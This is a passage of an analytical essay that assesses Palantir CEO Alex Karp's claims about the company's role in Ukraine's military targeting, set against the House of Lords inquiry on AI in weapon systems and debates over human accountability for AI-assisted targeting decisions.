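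The available reports suggest that Palantir is most important in headquarters. *Palantir's laboratory*, a 2026 article in the anonymous newsletter Events in Ukraine, suggests that Karp is exaggerating and that Ukraine uses Palantir only for higher-level operational planning and Delta for tactical work. The newsletter is hostile to both Palantir and the Ukrainian government, and the article is inconsistent, since it earlier gives Palantir a major role in coordinating drones at the front. But the split between planning and tactical work fits Grylls's report of users in brigade headquarters and TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, whose headline describes planning as the layer that Palantir "still owns".

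Marichka is a Ukrainian AI system for planning at brigade level and above. Its developers at the armed forces' research institute want to cut the time needed for planning decisions from six to twelve hours to minutes. They have so far tried it only on test data, so it doesn't yet replace any existing system or method.

Ukrainian officers have given little independent testimony about how the work is divided between Palantir's software and Delta. The officers Ignatius met were taking part in a demonstration Palantir had arranged, and military intelligence decided which unit CNN could visit in 2026. Soldiers talked to Méheut and Konovalova about Delta, but that was the subject of the article.

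Palantir's claim to do most of Ukraine's targeting is strongest today for long-range strikes. Fedorov named them among the joint projects with Palantir, and CNN saw the company's PRISMA platform being used to plan drone routes. The Insider notes that since March 2026 Ukrainian forces have regularly reported hitting targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front. Nobody has said how many of those strikes Palantir's software supported, so even for long-range strikes "most" is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

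But Karp probably didn't mean this in 2023. Tskhakaia recalled that Ukraine at first used about 97% of its satellite images for tactical purposes because it had no weapons that could strike further away. The tanks and artillery the spokesperson mentioned are also mainly targets near the front. Applying the 2023 claim to the long-range campaign of 2026 would make it more accurate than it probably was when Karp made it.

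### What Karp said in 2026

Karp gave a different account in Kyiv on 12 May 2026. He said Ukrainians had built one of the world's most important targeting systems: "Parts of that system are us, but a large part was built by them." UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* mentions the 2023 claim and describes him as "more cautious" now. Litnarovych's *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive* reports that he also told the interviewers he had to be "very careful" about Palantir's exact role, but that the company had a "very large role in a lot of the targeting acquisition".

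It isn't clear which system Karp meant. *AI and Ukraine's defence strategy*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, records that the ministry had presented Delta's Mission Control to visitors from Palantir. If Karp was talking about Delta, he was saying that it contains Palantir software, which would make the two much harder to compare. He may just as well have meant all of Ukraine's targeting software together.

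Karp went further in an interview for German readers that appeared the next day. According to the English text that the blogger paserbyp (2026) reposted in *Palantir*, he said Ukrainians write and control "almost all the code" themselves when they do air defence or targeting, and Palantir has no access. He said he couldn't say what they were doing and couldn't stop them. Yet in the same interview he called his products "an operating system for war".

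These remarks can be reconciled if Palantir supplies a platform on which Ukrainians build their own software, much as the maker of an operating system writes few of the programs that run on it. Karp told UNITED24 Media that Ukrainians take things Palantir built and make them much more useful, which suggests such an arrangement. But then "responsible for most of the targeting" was a very generous description of Palantir's part, because it credits the company with what Ukrainians do with its software.

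If Karp can't see what Ukrainians do with the software, he has to rely on them to tell him how much targeting it supports. His lack of access also seems to conflict with Palantir's earlier statement to Bergengruen that its models improve with each strike, unless the Ukrainians retrain the models themselves or pass the results back.

Karp doesn't seem to have withdrawn the 2023 claim, and a "very large role" is hardly a retreat from it. His more modest wording is probably explained in part by Delta becoming the army's common system during those three years. But on 1 December 2026, InternetUA's *Глава Palantir пояснив, чому пересувається з 18 охоронцями* (2026) reported that Karp travels with about 18 bodyguards because, he said, the Russians know that Palantir plays a decisive role in the war. No known change in Ukraine's software between May and December would account for this stronger claim.

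Karp's audiences explain the swings better. In Palo Alto he was speaking at his own company's event, soon after Palantir had signed a £75 million deal with Britain's Ministry of Defence. In Kyiv he was praising his hosts to a government-backed outlet. The Germans were worried about control of their data. In April the head of the Bundeswehr's cyber forces, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, had called it "simply inconceivable" at present to give industry staff access to the national database, and "We have no access" answered that objection. In December Karp was explaining why he had 18 bodyguards, which a small role in the war wouldn't have justified.

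Karp's statements are poor evidence of how much of Ukraine's targeting Palantir's software does, because their emphasis changes with the people he is trying to persuade. He was not necessarily lying on any of these occasions, since "most", "a large part" and "decisive" are vague enough to describe the same software.

### Who gains from a large figure?

Palantir is the most obvious beneficiary of Karp's claim. Saying that it does most of the targeting in Europe's largest war is excellent advertising to other armies and to investors, who valued the company at more than $440 billion by September 2026, according to Defense News' *Ousted Ukrainian defense chief lands Palantir CEO as first investor* (2026). The attention also feeds the political backlash against the company.

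Fedorov has interests on both sides. Karp is now his investor, but Fedorov built his reputation partly on Delta, so he had no obvious reason to credit Palantir with Delta's work. His remarks about Delta deserve some weight because they are less flattering to his future investor. Michael Burry, the investor who publicised the minister's comparison in June, would profit from a small figure because he holds options that gain value if Palantir's shares fall.

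A large figure is also useful to Russian media, which can present Ukrainian strikes as American ones if an American company is responsible for the targeting. Karp's boast lets them quote the company itself. The day after the report about his bodyguards, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty published *Кара за убитых детей. Глава западной компании Palantir боится мести России* ("Retribution for killed children: head of Western company Palantir fears Russia's revenge") (Chuprov, 2026). Karp's remark, as InternetUA reported it, had nothing to do with children.

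In July the Russian state broadcaster's site, Vesti.ru, accused Kyiv of using Palantir's technology to strike civilians (*Киев применяет Palantir для ударов по гражданским объектам и мирному населению*). The accusation rests on a document that came from a former officer of Ukraine's security service and reached Vesti through the Russian state news agency TASS, so it is very weak evidence of what the software does.

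The claim can also help to justify Russian attacks, because the larger Palantir's role sounds, the easier it is for Moscow to describe a data centre in a city as a military target. After Russia struck the De Novo data centre in Kyiv in September, a retired Russian colonel said that the strike would destroy databases used to hit facilities deep inside Russia. Sputnik's *Russia Targets Palantir-Linked Data Center in Ukraine, Complicating Kill Chain Targeting* (2026) linked the centre to Palantir, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its report is not enough to establish that Palantir used the building at all.

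## How did the claim figure in the House of Lords inquiry?

Karp's claim barely figured in the House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems. Palantir sent the inquiry a written submission and a witness within three months of the claim, but neither mentioned the claim or the company's work in Ukraine. Still, the peers spent almost ten months on a question Karp had raised in Palo Alto about who is responsible for a military decision that an algorithm helped to make.

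The Lords set up the committee on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly. The inquiry opened on 1 February and ran until 23 November, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023). Karp happened to make his remark on the day it opened. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had suggested the inquiry, and Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it. The members included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and a former head of the armed forces, Lord Houghton. They heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars' article *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee published its report, from which the article takes its title, on 1 December 2023.

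### Palantir's written evidence

In its April 2023 submission, Palantir urged the committee to look beyond autonomous weapons. It recommended the Pentagon's definition of such weapons, which depends on what a weapon can do without an operator, not on the technology inside it. This definition stays useful when the technology changes and avoids arguments about whether a machine "thinks" or "understands", words that Palantir considered unjustified for any AI now or in the foreseeable future.

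But the company warned that a definition limited to full autonomy would draw attention away from AI that feeds into human decisions. It wrote that such AI was already helping to "inform or drive decision making on the front lines". Palantir didn't say which front lines, though most readers in April 2023 would have thought of Ukraine. This is the closest the submission comes to discussing Ukraine. Palantir also listed "British, American, and allied armed forces" among its users, which may or may not include Ukraine's.

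Palantir doubted that anyone could build an acceptable general-purpose autonomous weapon, and compared the problem with self-driving cars. In 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla had "all the pieces", and in 2021 he was still promising a car that drove itself more reliably than a person. A car that copes with almost every situation can still kill someone in a rare one it doesn't recognise, and a battlefield has far more of those situations than a road. Palantir accepted autonomous weapons in their existing defensive roles, such as protecting ships. It thought there might also be room for a weapon that attacked only tanks, in certain weather and on certain terrain, but said even this might prove unfit for use after years of development. This caution seems reasonable, and it also suits a company whose main military product is software for human decision-makers.

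The submission makes a more original argument about accountability. When an officer orders a strike, a commander can ask afterwards why the officer believed the target was a combatant and whether the officer followed procedures, and can then hold the officer to account. With an autonomous weapon, investigators would find rules, thresholds and an expected error rate. That rate might be lower than a human's, but nobody would have made the moral judgement about that particular target. Palantir called this "a complete shift in kind" and said it would require new forms of oversight.

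Palantir also asked for regulation of its own industry. Models usually stop learning after training, and Palantir complained that people ignored the resulting brittleness or even misrepresented it for "commercial, programmatic, or publicity benefits". It wanted rules requiring developers to state the limits of their models, maintain them over the long term and describe them in "truthful, verifiable, and reproducible claims". It suggested adding these requirements to Article 36 reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful.

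Karp's statement about ten weeks earlier doesn't meet that standard, since he gave no figure that outsiders could verify. Palantir could reply that its proposal concerned the performance of AI models, not a chief executive's remarks at a company event. But a general who hears that one company is responsible for most of the targeting in a major war will naturally take this as a claim about how well the product performs.

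The submission described the people who use Palantir's tools as the "accountable human decision makers", so it also fits only the loose sense of Karp's word "responsible".

### Courtney Bowman's evidence

Courtney Bowman, Palantir's global director of privacy and civil liberties engineering, gave evidence on 20 April 2023 with Kenneth Payne of King's College London, James Black of the research institute RAND Europe and Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu. According to the transcript in the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), Bowman began with the workflow in Palantir's submission, in which image recognition finds possible targets for people to review. Bowman presented this as a way to act faster while making "sound decisions that are defensible".

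Lord Houghton later asked what risks a commander should weigh before authorising a machine to act by itself. Bowman answered that machines may be very good at quantitative assessments and recommendations, but that judging whether a target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians is proportionate requires a "moral human agent", which nobody knows how to program. The operator also has to know when to step in, and will struggle to make sound decisions about the system's recommendations without understanding its limits and what its confidence scores mean. Payne added the danger of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's judgement too uncritically.

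These answers weaken the reassurance that a human makes the final decision. If a sound decision depends on training and a clear display, an officer's approval does not by itself show that the officer was in control. Neither Bowman nor the peers applied this point to a particular war.

Bowman said of the hype around AI that some capabilities would prove extraordinarily valuable and others would "wash out", so buyers should demand results that last. Lord Lisvane asked whether this would happen organically or would need regulation and international agreement. "I do not know that regulation is necessary," Bowman replied, preferring firmer guidance and expectations. He was less supportive of regulation than the submission, which had said that formal regulation would help. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because the submission concerned the narrower problem of models failing in new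 conditions.

Bowman had at least two opportunities to bring up Ukraine. Dear told the committee that a friend had challenged him to name one major AI project that had changed how Britain's armed forces fight, and that neither of them could think of any. Bowman agreed with the sentiment. The question was about Britain, but Ukraine was an obvious comparison, since Palantir's chief executive had said the company did most of Ukraine's targeting. At the end, Lord Fairfax asked each witness for one recommendation. Bowman's was to "invest in field to learn", meaning that the government should move new technology quickly into real operations, where its problems show up. He could have cited Ukraine here too, as Palantir's best example of this approach.

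No peer asked about the claim either, although Reuters had reported it eleven weeks earlier. Payne made the session's only reference to Ukraine while warning against exaggerating the strength of rivals. He said the invasion had shown that the Russian military "was not as mighty as we perhaps feared".

There are innocent explanations for Bowman's silence. Bowman's job was privacy and civil liberties, the peers asked mainly about British policy, and details of Ukrainian operations were secret. But Palantir could have acknowledged publicly reported work without revealing secrets. Mentioning that work would have invited the peers to ask how long Ukrainian officers spent on each target and who checked the results, which a witness stressing human judgement might not have wanted.

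### Where the claim does appear

Drone Wars UK's *The arms race towards autonomous weapons* connects the claim to the hearing by quoting it as one of the company's boasts when introducing Bowman's employer. The article doesn't examine whether the claim is true. It says the witnesses tended to take a pro-industry view and favoured incentives over regulation. This describes Bowman's oral evidence fairly but leaves out the submission's request for rules.

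On 19 April, the day before Bowman's appearance, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, did discuss the war in Ukraine when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. The senators were considering how AI could improve the American military, and Sankar wanted them to buy more of it. Drone Wars quotes him as calling for at least 5% of the budget to go on "capabilities that will terrify our adversaries". The Lords submission has nothing like that line. The war was useful evidence for Sankar's spending case, but the Lords inquiry was about limits, and there the company presented itself as a careful supplier.

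The claim had no visible effect on the committee's recommendations. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024) reprints all 36 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations, and none names Palantir or Ukraine. A footnote or another witness may have mentioned the company in passing. Ukraine came up when the committee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, on 7 September 2023, but in connection with buying equipment.

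The government's text doesn't name Palantir either, and it mentions Ukraine only once, in explaining why ministers refused the committee's request to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Ministers said campaigners might use an official definition as the starting point for a ban, and called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time, given Russia's action in Ukraine".

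The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Six speakers referred to Ukraine and none to Palantir, according to Hansard (2024), the official record. Lord St John of Bletso came closest to mentioning the company when he said that Ukraine had "powerfully demonstrated" the power of AI in battlefield management. He could have meant Palantir's software, Delta or both. Earl Attlee argued that if Russian jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, a country fighting for survival will have to let the drone choose its own target, regardless of policy.

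Lord Mitchell, a member of the committee, regretted that the American company Anduril "did not cross our radar", because its weapons were now in use in Ukraine. Palantir had sent a witness to the committee a year earlier, and its software was in use in Ukraine at the time.

Peers used Gaza as their example when they discussed software that helps people find targets. Press reports had recently described Lavender, an Israeli AI system for identifying targets. Baroness Hodgson cited a report that each target received 20 seconds' consideration, and the Bishop of Newcastle mentioned a database of 37,000 potential targets. Their concern applies equally to Ukraine if strikes there follow as quickly as Karp has said. Lord Clement-Jones asked for the government's assessment of AI targeting systems under international humanitarian law. The minister, the Earl of Minto, ran out of time and promised to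 answer his questions on international law in writing.

### Who is accountable when software only advises?

The committee wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly over selecting and attacking targets. It concluded that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" and that operators need enough training to override a system. Ministers accepted nearly all of this.

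These principles work best for a weapon that might otherwise act alone. A decision-support system can easily satisfy them formally, because a person already approves each strike. Suppose a model marks a tractor near Kherson as a howitzer, an analyst accepts the label, and an officer with one minute to decide orders the strike. The officer made the decision and is accountable for it, but may have had no realistic way to discover the mistake. Blaming the officer alone could therefore be unfair, and it wouldn't fix the model.

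The Ministry of Defence takes a broader view of control, which includes the judgement of everyone who sets policy, tests the system, trains its operators, limits its use and investigates afterwards. In the tractor case, that would direct attention to whoever accepted the model for use in that terrain. This is fairer to the officer, but if twenty people each exercised a little control, it may be hard to hold any of them to account for the farmer's death. The ministry answers that the chain of command and existing safety rules already assign responsibility.

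Some of the committee's less prominent recommendations would probably do more for decision support than the general principle. The committee noted that armed forces may be unable to inspect the training data and processes behind a model that another company supplies. It wanted regular independent audits of AI after deployment, and it wanted developers to support their products for as long as the products are in use. Palantir had similarly proposed long-term maintenance assurances. In the tractor case, an audit might show that the model often makes this mistake in that season, which the officer could not learn from one image. The ministry said it would examine how to get "appropriate levels of model transparency" from suppliers, a weaker commitment than the one it gave on human control.

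It is less clear whether the recommendations cover software like Palantir's. The House of Lords had appointed the committee to consider "the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems", according to its page *AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. Enemark, an academic, pointed out in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the inquiry had concentrated on autonomous weapons, although most weapon systems that use AI are not autonomous. Another witness, the outside expert Yasmin Afina, urged the peers to go further and consider software used across the targeting cycle, for example to collect intelligence, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Palantir, which sells such software, had made much the same case.

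The committee proposed to define both fully autonomous weapons and "partially" autonomous ones, which have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions "such as identification, classification, interception and engagement". A model that picks out a howitzer in a satellite image performs the first two of these functions. But the proposed definition covers weapon systems, and it is debatable whether a map on an officer's laptop is part of one, since the map fires nothing but the battery may have no target without it. Ministers rejected the definition, so nobody had to settle the question.

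The peers had practical reasons for limiting the inquiry's scope. Baroness Hodgson told the House that because time was limited, they had "confined our conversations to lethal weapon systems". Autonomous weapons were also the subject of international negotiations that Britain could try to influence. But this scope excluded much of the work that matters in Ukraine. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note that decision-support systems have a wider role in the targeting cycle than autonomous weapons, which operate only while a mission is being carried out. By the time an officer decides whether to fire, software may already have determined which places the analysts looked at and which targets came first on the list.

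The government's commitment may cover more than the committee requested. The committee asked for meaningful human control in all AI-enabled autonomous weapons that Britain deploys. Ministers replied with a commitment covering "AI-enabled military systems", which on a natural reading includes decision support. The commitment would then apply to British officers using Palantir's software but not to Ukrainian officers using it, because a British policy doesn't bind Ukraine's armed forces.

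Phil Morris, Palantir's head of defence AI in the UK, appeared before the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) inquiry on 27 February 2024. The inquiry's report acknowledged that military AI raises important ethical questions but, to avoid duplicating the Lords' work on autonomous weapons, concentrated on Britain's ability to develop and use AI, according to UK Parliament. The two inquiries therefore largely left out the ethics of software that advises on targets.

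### Ukraine and Palantir's British contract

Ukraine came up again in Parliament in February 2026 as a reason for buying Palantir's software. The company had signed a three-year, £75 million agreement with the Ministry of Defence in 2022, before Karp's remarks in Palo Alto, and the Labour government then negotiated a new one. Answering an urgent question in the Commons on 10 February, a defence minister called Palantir a "strategic supplier" whose platforms support operational planning and decision-making. The minister said the previous government had signed the first agreement because faster decisions were becoming more important, and because of "the impact that that technology has had in operations, including in Ukraine", according to Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026).

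This statement is much more modest than Karp's. It doesn't attribute any share of Ukraine's targeting to Palantir, and "that technology" could refer to fast decision-making software in general, including Delta. Still, the government was treating Ukraine's experience as a reason to buy from Palantir in particular, which only makes sense if Palantir's products had contributed to the results.

When the Lords discussed the answer the next day, peers objected to the lack of competition for the contract. Lord Sarfraz had raised a similar issue in the 2023 inquiry, when he asked Bowman whether the armed forces might become locked in to large suppliers because switching would cost too much. Bowman recommended open standards that let customers move their data from one system to another, and said companies that want to win "on their own merits" should accept them. The committee found widespread concern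 about the ministry's procurement and recommended that independent executives overhaul how it buys AI.

Open standards make it easier to leave a supplier, but they don't show whether a rival would have been better or cheaper. A competition could have tested that by having Palantir and its rivals work on the same British data. Without one, the ministry has to rely more on Palantir's record in Britain and Ukraine, and the public can't check the Ukrainian part.
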